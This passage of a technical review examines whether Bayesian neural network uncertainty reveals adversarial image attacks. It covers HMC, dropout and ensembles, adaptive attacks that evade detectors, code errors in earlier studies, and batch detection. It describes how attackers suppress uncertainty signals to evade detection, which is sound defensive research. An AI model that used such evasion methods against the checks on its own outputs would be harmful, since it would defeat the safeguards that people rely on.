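The attack did only 4 and 9 percentage points better than random noise against the HMC network, compared with 49 and 94 points better against the ordinary network. But noise alone changed the HMC network's labels three to eight times as often as the ordinary network's, which fits Izmailov and colleagues' finding that noise badly affects networks sampled with HMC.

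An attack that changes the predicted label does little harm if the network is uncertain about the new label. The average entropy of the HMC network's predictions on attacked images rose from 0.47 at the smaller perturbation limit to 0.59 at the larger one. The ordinary network's fell from 0.45 to 0.03, so at the larger limit it was confidently wrong about nearly every image.

However, the HMC network was almost as uncertain about noisy images, with average entropies of 0.33 and 0.53. A threshold that rejected most of the attacked images would probably also reject many noisy images that people can easily read. Like density, uncertainty in this experiment mainly showed that something had altered the image.

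Gal and Smith do not report how often the HMC network gave a wrong label with over 90% confidence, which is the error their theorem rules out. The attack was also optimised only to change labels, not to keep uncertainty low. Later evaluations with stronger attacks were much less favourable.

### Holes in dropout uncertainty

HMC is too slow for large networks, so Gal and Smith also tested Monte Carlo dropout, this time on the real MNIST digits. On a similar two-dimensional map, dropout's uncertainty had "holes", regions far from the training digits where its mutual information is close to zero but HMC's is higher. In one example from Smith and Gal, a dropout network confidently labelled a meaningless shape as a 2.

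They explain the holes by the shape of the posterior, which has many separate peaks, each a group of similar weight settings that fit the data. Dropout's samples all come from one trained network, so they stay near one peak. The objective behind dropout also encourages this, because it penalises an approximation heavily for including implausible weights but only lightly for leaving out plausible ones. If all the networks near one peak agree about a meaningless image, mutual information is zero, even if networks near other peaks would disagree.

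Smith and Gal also found large regions far from the data where mutual information was low but the entropy of the averaged prediction was high. These holes are not dangerous, because the sampled networks all give similar predictions there and none of them is confident.

Holes in the uncertainty estimate, where mutual information is low far from any training digit, are easy to find. Gal and Smith found them by searching a grid over the latent space, which requires only the network's outputs and no gradients, and then decoded them into images. The dropout network gave 76% of these images a class probability above 0.9, compared with 60% of meaningless images made with the fast gradient sign method. The sample was only 15 images, so the difference amounts to two or three images.

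An ensemble of dropout networks trained from different random starts should cover several peaks of the posterior. Combining their samples filled some of the holes, while an ensemble of ordinary networks left more of them. The improvement on perturbed digits was modest. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the momentum iterative method changed the label for 37% of images with one dropout network and 26% with an ensemble of four. At a limit of 0.175, it did so for 91% and 79%. Smith and Gal caution that an ensemble need not match the posterior, because it weights every network equally and random starts may not reach all the peaks equally often.

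The maps show only a two-dimensional slice of pixel space. HMC had no visible holes in that slice, but this is weak evidence about the other 782 directions, where almost all of a typical perturbation lies.

### Photographs of cats and dogs

The density of photographs is unknown, so Smith and Gal instead tested whether uncertainty could detect attacks. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, retrained its last layer to separate cats from dogs, and applied dropout only to that layer. They measured how well uncertainty separated attacked photographs from a mixture of clean and randomly noisy ones. The table shows the AUROC at the smaller of two attack sizes. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

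| Attack | Mutual information | Entropy of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.557 | 0.426 |
| Basic iterative method (repeated small steps) | 0.728 | 0.071 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.657 | 0.048 |

Entropy did far worse than guessing on the two iterative attacks because the network was usually more confident about attacked photographs than about ordinary ones. Reversing the rule to flag unusually confident predictions would have given AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.952, but an attacker could avoid that detector by stopping the attack earlier.

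Mutual information still helped, but whenever the averaged network gives a wrong label more than 90% probability, mutual information is below the level that Gal and Smith's theorem requires away from the data. To catch such an error, a detector therefore needs a lower threshold than the theorem's, and it relies on ordinary photographs having even lower mutual information.

Gal and Smith later repeated the test on a different network, with dropout before every convolutional layer. The AUROC was 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five. Counting only the attacks that changed the label, it was 0.61 and 0.74. (Their text says they used the fast gradient method with a limit of 0.2 per pixel, but the caption of their results names the momentum iterative method.)

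An AUROC of 0.77 is too low for a practical defence. If the uncertainty scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 5% of unattacked photographs would catch about 27% of attacked ones. Catching 90% of attacked photographs would mean rejecting about 59% of unattacked ones. For the single network, a threshold with the same 5% rejection rate would catch about 12% of attacked photographs.

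### Equal density, different uncertainty

The concentric spheres are another test with a known density, and here uncertainty clearly did not follow density. Density is the same all over a sphere, but Bekasov and Murray's model with posterior sampling was confident on ordinary points and uncertain at the worst point they found.

Their model predicts the class from a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates, with a separate weight for each. At a typical point, all the coordinates are small and errors in the weights largely cancel. A point on one of the axes has only one non-zero coordinate, so its prediction depends on the error in a single weight. If the errors were independent and equally large, the prediction would be about 13 times as uncertain on an axis as at a typical point, although both points have the same density. The uncertainty at each point reflects how well the training data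 determine the combination of weights that affects its prediction.

For the defence this is a good result, because density alone could not have revealed such points.

Bekasov and Murray also tested variational inference, a family of approximations that includes dropout. They fitted a Gaussian to the posterior, and it visibly missed the large weights that the true solution needs. Its predictions were still close to those from sampling. The right class had an average probability of 0.991, compared with 0.976 from sampling, and the wrong class had a probability of 0.606 at the worst point, compared with 0.558. A more flexible version matched the shape of the posterior more closely but gave the wrong class a higher probability, 0.678, at its worst point. Better approximate inference, which Gal and Smith call for, therefore does not always give better uncertainty.

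### Measurements with estimated densities

In *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, Park (2023) requires a model's predictive variance to be higher for inputs that are less probable in the training data. Park argues that common approximations to Bayesian inference often give unreliable uncertainty, and designs network layers that satisfy this requirement by construction.

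Some recent work tests how closely uncertainty follows density in other models. The simplest test, in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), uses one input dimension and compares epistemic uncertainty with negative log density on a curve that has dense, sparse and empty stretches. The sparse stretches also have five times as much label noise as the dense ones, so higher uncertainty there could come from either the lower density or the extra noise.

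In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured mutual information across seven classifiers, ranging from nearest neighbours to neural networks. To estimate density, they trained a network to tell real records from uniform noise. In theory, the network's score for a class minus its score for noise equals log p(x|y) plus a constant.

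On Adult, a set of census records with 12 features, disagreement rose sharply as density fell. On HELOC, a set of credit applications with 23 features, disagreement went up and down as density fell, but it was still lowest for the densest records.

They also used density to guide counterfactual explanations, which change a record so that it gets a different decision. Without the density term, the seven classifiers accepted the changed records less often on all four real datasets, by 4 to 17 percentage points. This evidence is useful because it comes from changing the density of the inputs, not just from observing a correlation.

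The link between uncertainty and density is weaker evidence for a Bayesian defence than it looks. The score measures the density of one class, so it is also low where the other class is common. Seven different kinds of classifier can also disagree because of their designs, even where data are plentiful.

In Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, the density link arises in a different way. They studied networks that predict properties of molecules and have a Bayesian output layer. If zᵢ are the features that the network computes and σᵢ the standard deviations of the output weights, the variance of the prediction is approximately

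Σᵢ zᵢ²σᵢ².

This formula does not include distance from the training data. Doubling every feature quadruples the variance, and an input with small features gets a low variance however unusual it is. The 5% of test molecules with the highest uncertainty had larger features and lay near the sparse edges of the data in a two-dimensional projection. Uncertainty followed density there because unusual molecules tended to get large features, but the formula does not guarantee that an attacked input will. Choi and colleagues strengthened the link by changing how they trained the network.

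For photographs, the closest measurement is of image generators' uncertainty about their own output, not classifiers' uncertainty about the photographs they receive. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) correlates a generator's uncertainty with estimates of how well real data support each generated image, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For whole images, uncertainty about the features computed by CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, indicated reliability better than uncertainty about pixel values.

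Density may also be the wrong standard. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that mutual information estimates avoidable error, the part of a model's error that the best possible predictor would not make. They measured this error on CIFAR-10 photographs that many people had labelled, and compared fourteen uncertainty methods. The methods ranked very differently by avoidable error than by out-of-distribution detection, for which the ideal score is a ratio of two densities. A method that follows density well may therefore be poor at finding a classifier's mistakes. The photographs were not attacked, so the experiment does not show which methods would find mistakes that an attacker causes.

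### From two dimensions to photographs

Experiments in two dimensions can underestimate as well as overestimate how well uncertainty follows density. *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including HMC, ensembles, dropout and SNGP. On two interlocking crescents, which vary in both directions of a plane, only SNGP and another distance-based method reliably flagged points far from the data. On a second dataset, whose clusters lay along a line in the plane, ensemble members disagreed in all directions away from the line, and HMC and dropout showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

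Penrod and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry, arguing that data on a line leave the networks free to differ away from it. If they are right, D'Angelo and Henning's negative results in the plane may understate how uncertain networks are off an image manifold. But a line is flat, like the subspaces in Izmailov and colleagues' proof, so the result may not carry over to images. Results for HMC and dropout on the line also varied greatly between random restarts, which suggests the HMC runs had not explored the whole posterior.

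They conclude that detection through uncertainty is "generally assured" for data on a low-dimensional manifold, such as natural images. This claim is too strong. Their supporting evidence from real images is that networks trained on MNIST were more uncertain about images of clothing, but the cats-and-dogs scores of 0.53 to 0.77 contradict the claim for perturbed photographs. All their methods were also similarly vulnerable to changes along the line.

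Results on Manifold MNIST are probably too optimistic. The dataset's 5,000 training images cover a two-dimensional map about as densely as a 71 by 71 grid, so nearly every valid digit is very close to a training image. A network can therefore accept almost all valid digits even if it is uncertain everywhere except near its training images. Covering a 40-dimensional manifold with the same spacing would take about 10⁷⁴ images, so a new photograph is much further from every training photograph than an attack moves it. The network has to stay certain over these long distances along the manifold and become uncertain over a very short distance off it, which Manifold MNIST hardly tests.

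The decoded digits are also unusually clean, with no camera noise around the surface. An intermediate test could use colour images from a generator with a known number of free inputs, like the one Pope and colleagues used for pictures of dogs. Researchers could move each image the same distance along the generator's surface, off it in a random direction, and off it in an adversarial direction, then compare how fast uncertainty rises. Izmailov and colleagues have already run HMC on images the size of those in CIFAR-10, so the experiment is feasible, though it would take a lot of computation.

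## Does uncertainty still warn when an attacker adapts to it?

Most of the attacks on Bayesian networks described so far tried only to change the predicted label. An attacker who knows that a defence rejects uncertain inputs can also try to keep the uncertainty low. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly tested whether detectors still work against attackers who adapt to them.

### The first dropout detector

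Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that perturbed images lie off the data manifold and looked for signs of this in two measurements:

- the density of training images of the predicted class around the input, which they estimated from the values in the network's last hidden layer;
- the variance of the network's outputs over 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout.

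A low density shows that an image is far from every training image of its predicted class. Feinman and colleagues added dropout variance to detect images that lie close to that class without belonging to it, because the density of such images may look normal.

Smith and Gal show that the variance is proportional to the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. For ten networks, five that output 0.99 and five that output 0.01, that term is 0.69 bits and the full mutual information is 0.92 bits.

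A logistic regression combining the two measurements had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST and between 0.85 and 0.93 on several standard tasks. The comparison group included noisy images as well as clean ones, so the detector did more than identify altered images. But the attacks were designed only to fool the classifier.

In one of their experiments on MNIST digits, the estimated density for the original class fell as an attack progressed, while the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed at about the point where the label changed. This suggests that an attacker could adapt by continuing past that point until the image looked typical of the wrong class.

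### Three kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the work on dropout, against attackers with three levels of knowledge.

- **Zero knowledge:** the attacker targets the classifier and does not know that a detector exists.
- **Limited knowledge:** the attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has no access to it. The attacker trains a similar model on other data, attacks that model and hopes that the images also fool the original.
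- **Perfect knowledge:** the attacker knows the classifier and the detector completely.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. Six were much less effective than claimed, even against an attacker with zero knowledge of the detector. With perfect knowledge of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

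Their adaptive attacks look for the changed image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term keeps the change small. The second is low only if the image both gets the wrong label and passes the detector. The constant c balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of ℓ is critical, because the obvious choice often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. For example, if ℓ varies over several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of c works.

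One of the detectors was an MNIST network with an extra class for attacked images. It caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the extra class. Attacks aimed directly at the extended network always succeeded, and the average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the increase was less than 5%.

Later papers describe the dropout detector's performance differently. Smith and Gal call it a partial exception to the failures, while Feng and colleagues say that Carlini and Wagner broke it. Both descriptions fit if it was one of the two detectors that helped on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, none of the ten detectors forced the attacker to make visible changes.

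Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them. Their results show that several ways of measuring the difference between adversarial and natural images stop working once an attacker optimises against them. This does not refute the off-manifold view, because an image can be off the manifold and still pass ten imperfect detectors.

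### Errors in the study of cats and dogs

Carlini and Wagner warned against testing defences only on MNIST. Smith and Gal therefore tested dropout uncertainty on photographs of cats and dogs, where mutual information detected attacks with an AUROC of up to 0.728. They did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence, since attacks could still succeed without visibly changing the image.

They also wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their own tests on the photographs, attacks succeeded more often with dropout in all six combinations of attack and size limit. The momentum iterative method, for example, changed the label of 91.7% of photographs with dropout on and 74.3% with it off. Dropout also made the network less accurate on ordinary photographs, so unstable predictions may explain part of the difference.

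Smith and Gal identified a more basic problem. An attacker who only tries to make a network confidently wrong also limits the network's epistemic uncertainty as measured by mutual information, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. With two classes, the limit is 0.08 bits when the wrong label's averaged probability is 0.99, and 0.011 bits when it is 0.999.

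When Feng and colleagues examined the code for this study, they found three errors.

- The network used batch normalisation, which rescales internal values, and the code left it in training mode, where the rescaling depends on the other images in the batch. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate groups, so the outputs could depend on which group an image was in.
- The code for adding noise cut off pixel values at 1, although they ran up to 255. This erased most of the detail and made the noisy images look very similar, so the network was very certain about them.
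- The attack applied the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, to outputs that were already probabilities. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.73. It gave the attack misleading information about the network and weakened it.

The comparison group included noisy images, whose artificially low uncertainty made attacked images look unusually uncertain. As an extreme example, if half the comparison images were noisy and all of them had lower uncertainty than every attacked photograph, an overall AUROC of 0.728 would correspond to only 0.456 against clean photographs, slightly worse than guessing.

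After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues found that detection was no better than chance and that epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. They also designed a stronger attack. It first fooled the network with dropout off, then took 40 steps to lower the uncertainty with dropout on. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector. The original AUROCs are therefore not evidence that dropout uncertainty reveals attacks. Gal and Smith's later scores of 0.63 and 0.77 came from a different network, which Feng and colleagues did not re-examine.

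### Slopes that cancel off the manifold

Carbone and colleagues show that slopes pointing off the manifold cancel when averaged over the posterior. This gives a different reason to expect Bayesian networks to be robust, because it hinders the attacker's search for a harmful direction and does not depend on rejecting uncertain inputs. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training fits the labels perfectly everywhere on the manifold, so any slope in the error must point off it. For each such network, they construct another with the opposite slope by adding a function that is zero on the manifold. Both fit the data equally well, so the posterior weights them equally if the prior favours neither.

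The argument also links vulnerability to the manifold's dimension. If natural images filled a ball in pixel space around some photograph, no direction from that photograph would lead immediately off the manifold, and a perfectly trained network would resist gradient-based attacks within the ball. Robustness does not require natural images to fill such a ball, since a network can also be robust at many points of a low-dimensional manifold.

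The theorem assumes a smooth manifold, perfect training, an uninformative prior and sampling from the true posterior. Carbone and colleagues do not expect moderate departures from these conditions to matter much. They suggest that high accuracy may indicate robustness in a Bayesian network, and that approximations that need less computation may also give good protection.

If training is literally perfect, the averaging is unnecessary. The usual measures of error cannot fall below zero, and a smooth function has no slope at its minimum. So if the error at a photograph is exactly zero, it has no slope there for the attacker to follow, even with a single ordinary network. The network's raw scores can still have a slope that the attacker can follow, so the cancellation argument is more useful when applied to those scores.

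Even then, it covers only the starting point. Suppose two equally plausible networks have log-odds for the correct class of

5 + 10v − 1000v² and 5 − 10v − 1000v²,

where v is the distance moved off the manifold. At v = 0, both give the correct class a probability of 0.993, and their slopes cancel. At v = 0.1, the log-odds are −4 and −6. The averaged probability of the correct class is now 0.01, and the mutual information is only about 0.005 bits. An attack that begins with a small random step away from the photograph would find the downward slope that the networks share.

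A completely uninformative prior would presumably also include networks that curve the other way, and these would restore the disagreement. But this is not part of the theorem, and practical priors favour some functions over others. The theorem also does not cover attacks that don't use slopes, or guarantee that the model is uncertain about a perturbed image.

Carbone and colleagues found that, on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the average slope shrank as they included more posterior samples. This is weaker evidence of protection than it may seem, because the fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by the full amount however small the slope is. Suppose the networks share a slope of 1, but each deviates from it by about 10. Averaging 100 networks reduces the deviation to about 1, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 0.1. The average slope gets smaller, but its direction better indicates which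 changes will fool all the networks.

### Re-running the experiments

Carbone and colleagues also reported that gradient attacks failed against their Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues re-ran these tests with corrected code. They used the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within its size limit after each one. The table gives accuracy on attacked MNIST digits.

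| Network and attack | Originally reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, fast gradient sign method | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference, fast gradient sign method | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

There was already reason to doubt the original results. PGD should do more damage than a single-step attack, but it appeared to do slightly less. The attacks also seemed to do no harm at all, since the HMC network's accuracy on unperturbed images was only about 95%.

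Feng and colleagues found the double softmax here too. With ten classes, it turns complete certainty into a probability of 0.23. The networks also produced such large scores that the slopes were exactly zero for many images, so the attack had no direction to follow. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unchanged network.

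The original attack also averaged the slopes of the individual networks' errors, although the defence uses the averaged prediction. Suppose one sampled network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. If their scores are equally sensitive to the image, averaging the slopes of their errors puts about 91% of the weight on the second network, which the attack has already fooled. Using the slope of the averaged prediction's error instead puts about 99% on the first network, which is still keeping the answer correct.

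Feng and colleagues dispute these experiments but call the theorem correct. A network trained on a finite number of digits does not meet the theorem's conditions, so the failure is consistent with the theorem, but the results contradict the expectation that much of the protection would survive in practice.

Feng and colleagues found similar problems in other studies. A 2021 test of a regularisation method attacked only one randomly chosen network at a time and used a step size of at least 10,000, although pixel values run from 0 to 1. Another study, which trained Bayesian networks on attacked images, reported 40% accuracy on attacked FashionMNIST images because of the double softmax and averaged slopes. They put the corrected figure at around 6%.

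Earlier negative results had received less attention. Feng and colleagues credit Grosse and colleagues with attacking both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier in 2018. They also cite a 2021 thesis by Blaas, which found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

### Accuracy under a working attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks using HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two kinds of variational inference, one that approximates the posterior over weights and one that works with the functions the networks represent. The attacker knew everything about the model and averaged ten posterior samples at each step. Gal and Smith's much milder attack on an HMC network had drawn a new network at each step, which gives the attacker a noisier direction to follow.

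The table shows accuracy for small convolutional networks before and after PGD. The largest change per pixel was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on FashionMNIST.

| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.34% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 8.02% |
| HMC | 99.26% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 5.37% |
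| Variational, over weights | 99.21% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 5.50% |
| Variational, over functions | 99.27% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 5.45% |

No Bayesian network was more robust than the ordinary one. With smaller perturbations, accuracy varied considerably with the random start and the training settings, but the Bayesian networks had no clear advantage. Elsewhere, the paper gives the HMC network's accuracy on clean MNIST digits as about 96%, and it does not explain why the figures differ.

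### Measuring detection

Low accuracy under attack would not matter much if the networks were uncertain about their mistakes. To test whether they were, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and ranked them by total uncertainty. They rejected the most uncertain images, from 0% to 99% in steps of 1%, and measured accuracy on the rest at each step. The detection score is the average of these accuracies.

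Suppose the network labels all clean images correctly and all attacked ones incorrectly. Accuracy then starts at 50%.

- A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once it has rejected half the mixture. Feng and colleagues give its score as 87.5.
- A random detector rejects both kinds equally often. Accuracy stays at 50%, and so does the score.
- The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero. They give its score as 12.5.

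The scores of 87.5 and 12.5 are based on the slightly wrong assumption that accuracy changes linearly as images are rejected. After a perfect detector has rejected 25 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 75 have correct labels, so accuracy is 67%, not the 75% a straight line would give. The exact limits are about 84.7 and 15.3.

Feng and colleagues used PGD only to change the label. They also used a two-stage attack called PGD+, which takes 40 steps to change the label and then another 40 to lower the total uncertainty. The table gives the detection scores.

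| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Variational, over weights | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| Variational, over functions | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 |

Networks using the approximate methods were usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, even when the attack had not targeted uncertainty. This is expected from the entropy limit, because PGD keeps perturbing the image after the label has changed. On CIFAR-10, where HMC required too much computation, the approximate methods scored about 20 under PGD+.

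For the approximate methods, uncertainty evidently does not rise reliably with distance from the manifold in the directions an attacker chooses. If it did, changes as large as 0.3 per pixel should be easier to detect than smaller ones.

Attackers can also hide images that belong to no known class. When the digit networks received a mixture of digits and clothing, all four methods scored about 84, close to the maximum. After Feng and colleagues changed the clothing images to make the networks more certain about them, the score fell to 47.2 for HMC and to between 15.5 and 20.0 for the others. A picture of a shoe with each pixel changed by at most 0.3 is still far from any digit, so distance from the training data did not protect the networks.

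### How much better inference helps

Gal and Smith blamed poor approximate inference for the weaknesses of practical Bayesian networks. The detection scores partly support this explanation. On MNIST under PGD+, HMC's score stayed at about 60, while the approximate methods' scores fell to between 17 and 27. HMC also did best on FashionMNIST.

But HMC scored only 41 on FashionMNIST, so on average it rejected clean images before attacked ones. Its MNIST score is better than chance but still too low for a practical defence. HMC also did not improve accuracy, and under the fast gradient sign method one of the variational methods detected attacks on MNIST slightly better (88.5 compared with 86.7).

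Feng and colleagues trained the HMC network on 10,000 MNIST images to save memory. If the other networks were trained on all 60,000, HMC's higher uncertainty about attacked images could come partly from its smaller training set.

The HMC run may also have explored too little of the posterior. Feng and colleagues discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, taking 20 steps of size 0.001 before each sample. With the usual HMC settings, a weight moves by about 0.02 between samples, or about 0.2 over 100 samples if the moves are independent. Both distances are small compared with a typical prior standard deviation of 1, although steep slopes in the posterior can move weights further.

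The network's response to noise weakly supports the suspicion that the run stayed close to one solution. Its score on a mixture of clean and very noisy digits was 99.95, which implies that it mislabelled at most about 6% of the noisy ones. But Gal and Smith's HMC network changed its label for 23% of images under milder noise, and Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks sampled with HMC were sensitive to noise. This evidence is weak because the prior and the data differed between the studies.

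These tests are therefore strong evidence that HMC, as researchers can currently run it, does not make a network safe, but they are weaker evidence about the exact posterior. The network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks are robust. Better inference alone may not be enough, because even an exact posterior can give low uncertainty far from the data under some priors.

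Gal and Smith's theorem also doesn't use total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues used it because they saw no advantage in epistemic uncertainty. An attack that pushes total uncertainty towards zero must also push mutual information towards zero. But mutual information could still be higher for attacked images than for clean ones, even when both values are small, so scores based on it would make the HMC result more informative.

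### From robust detection to robust classification

Tramèr's conversion of a robust detector into a robust classifier, which Feng and colleagues cite, gives a general reason to doubt that detection offers an easy way out. Suppose a defence accepts every natural image with the correct label, and never accepts a wrong label for any image within distance ε of a natural one. Someone changes a natural image x by at most ε/2, producing x′. One can recover the correct label in two steps:

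1. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ until the defence accepts one.
2. Return the label of the accepted image.

The search must succeed because the defence accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any other accepted image the search could return is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label must also be correct. If the defence accepts only 80% of natural images, the guarantee covers only those 80%.

The search is too slow to run in practice, but the result is a useful check on new claims. If a detector reliably stops changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, then a classifier with the same coverage that is robust to changes of 4/255 must exist. If that classifier would be far better than any known one, the claim is more likely to come from a weak evaluation than from a real advance.

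According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training (training a network on attacked images) is the only approach whose measured robustness to perturbations of the usual sizes has held up for nearly a decade. They want future work to combine it with proper Bayesian inference. They think existing attempts change the training objective so that training no longer approximates the posterior.

### Testing batches of images

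The detector in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images could come from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. Tramèr's argument does not apply directly, because the detector does not accept or reject individual images.

USAD stands for Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, but its uncertainty is not Bayesian and does not measure disagreement between networks. It uses two statistics computed from one classifier's features:

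- variance discrepancy, which compares how widely the features spread within each set of images;
- perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, which adds random noise to each image and compares how the features respond.

The spread statistic is based on the view that attacked images lie off the image manifold. Zhou and colleagues argue that leaving the manifold makes the features spread either more or less widely. The noise statistic is based on the assumption that attacked images tend to lie near decision boundaries, where small changes have larger effects.

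USAD combines the two statistics, allowing for their correlation. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles images between the batch and the reference set and recalculates the combined statistic. This limits the false alarm rate to a chosen level, which was 5% in the experiments.

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector against adaptive attacks, designed to fool the classifier while keeping the relevant statistic low. The table shows how often each test detected batches of CIFAR-10 images attacked with a limit of 4/255 per pixel.

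| Test and attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only, ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread only, adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Noise response only, ordinary PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Noise response only, adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD, ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD, adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Feature spread was the clearest sign of an attack when the attacker ignored it, but the weakest when the attacker targeted it. The response to noise was harder to suppress. To evade USAD, an attacker must control both statistics at once, which may explain why USAD was more robust than either statistic alone.

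These results are more encouraging than those for single-image detectors, partly because small differences add up over a batch. But an attacker can lower the detection rate by sending fewer perturbed images. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD's detection rate fell to 90% when 60% of the images were clean, and to 35% when 80% were. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that as the share of attacked images approaches zero, the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate.

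The alarm also does not show whether anyone perturbed an image, or which one. A harmless change that affects the same statistics, such as a new type of camera, can trigger it. At a 5% false alarm rate, a service that receives a million clean images a day in separate batches of 10 would get about 5,000 false alarms. USAD is therefore better for monitoring a stream of images than for deciding whether to trust the label of one photograph.

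## Medical images, text, malware and molecules

The argument for uncertainty-based rejection can extend beyond photographs, but it requires that the data lie near a thin region of input space, that some transformations leave labels unchanged, and that uncertainty rises when an attack moves an input out of that region. Medical images, text, computer programs and molecules differ from photographs, and from each other, in all three respects.

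### Medical images

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compared seven radiology datasets with ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. The radiology tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a brain scan shows a tumour or a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. They estimated intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbouring images and found that it varied within both groups but did not separate the radiology datasets from the others. Scans therefore seem to have an image manifold in the same limited sense as photographs.

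The groups differed more clearly in what Konz and Mazurowski call label sharpness:

K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖,

where the maximum is over all pairs in a sample of 1,000 images. The labels are 0 and 1, so K is one divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. It was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for radiology and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for natural images, so the closest such pairs were about 2.5 times nearer to each other in radiology. (The units are unclear. These values imply distances of 4,000 and 10,000, but two colour images of 224 × 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper states.)

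The estimate probably misses the cases where the smallest changes alter the diagnosis, because it mostly compares scans of different patients, whose anatomy differs throughout the image. In a grey 224 × 224 scan, adding a tumour that covers 10 by 10 pixels and is 0.3 brighter than the tissue around it moves the scan by a Euclidean distance of 3. An attack that changes every pixel by 4/255 moves it by 3.5, so a network that ignored all changes up to that length would miss the tumour. The largest change to a single pixel distinguishes the two much better, at 0.3 for the tumour and 0.016 for the attack.

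Konz and Mazurowski also trained six convolutional networks on 500 to 1,750 images from each dataset and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The attacks typically did more damage on the radiology datasets, as in a 2021 study by Ma and colleagues that they cite. Across the six networks, the correlation between label sharpness and damage ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for changes of 1/255 per pixel, and from 0.18 to 0.58 for 8/255. If each correlation is based on eleven points, one per dataset, it has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Three of the six correlations did so at 1/255 and none at 8/255. The evidence that radiology networks are more vulnerable is therefore stronger than the evidence that label sharpness is the cause.

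According to a theorem in the same paper, the distance within which a network is guaranteed to be correct shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The theorem requires a limit on how steeply the network's output can change anywhere in pixel space, but the result linking this steepness to K covers only images on the manifold. The output may therefore change much more steeply under an attack that leaves the manifold.

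Whether mirroring a scan changes its label depends on the diagnostic task. A mirrored chest X-ray still shows fluid around a lung, though on the other side. It also shows the heart on the right, which occurs naturally only in a few people with a rare condition. Mirroring therefore greatly lowers the image's probability density, even if the label is "fluid around a lung" and stays the same. If the task is to detect the rare condition, mirroring changes the label too. A mirrored left knee looks like an ordinary right knee, so mirroring should have little effect on its probability density or on a diagnosis of arthritis.

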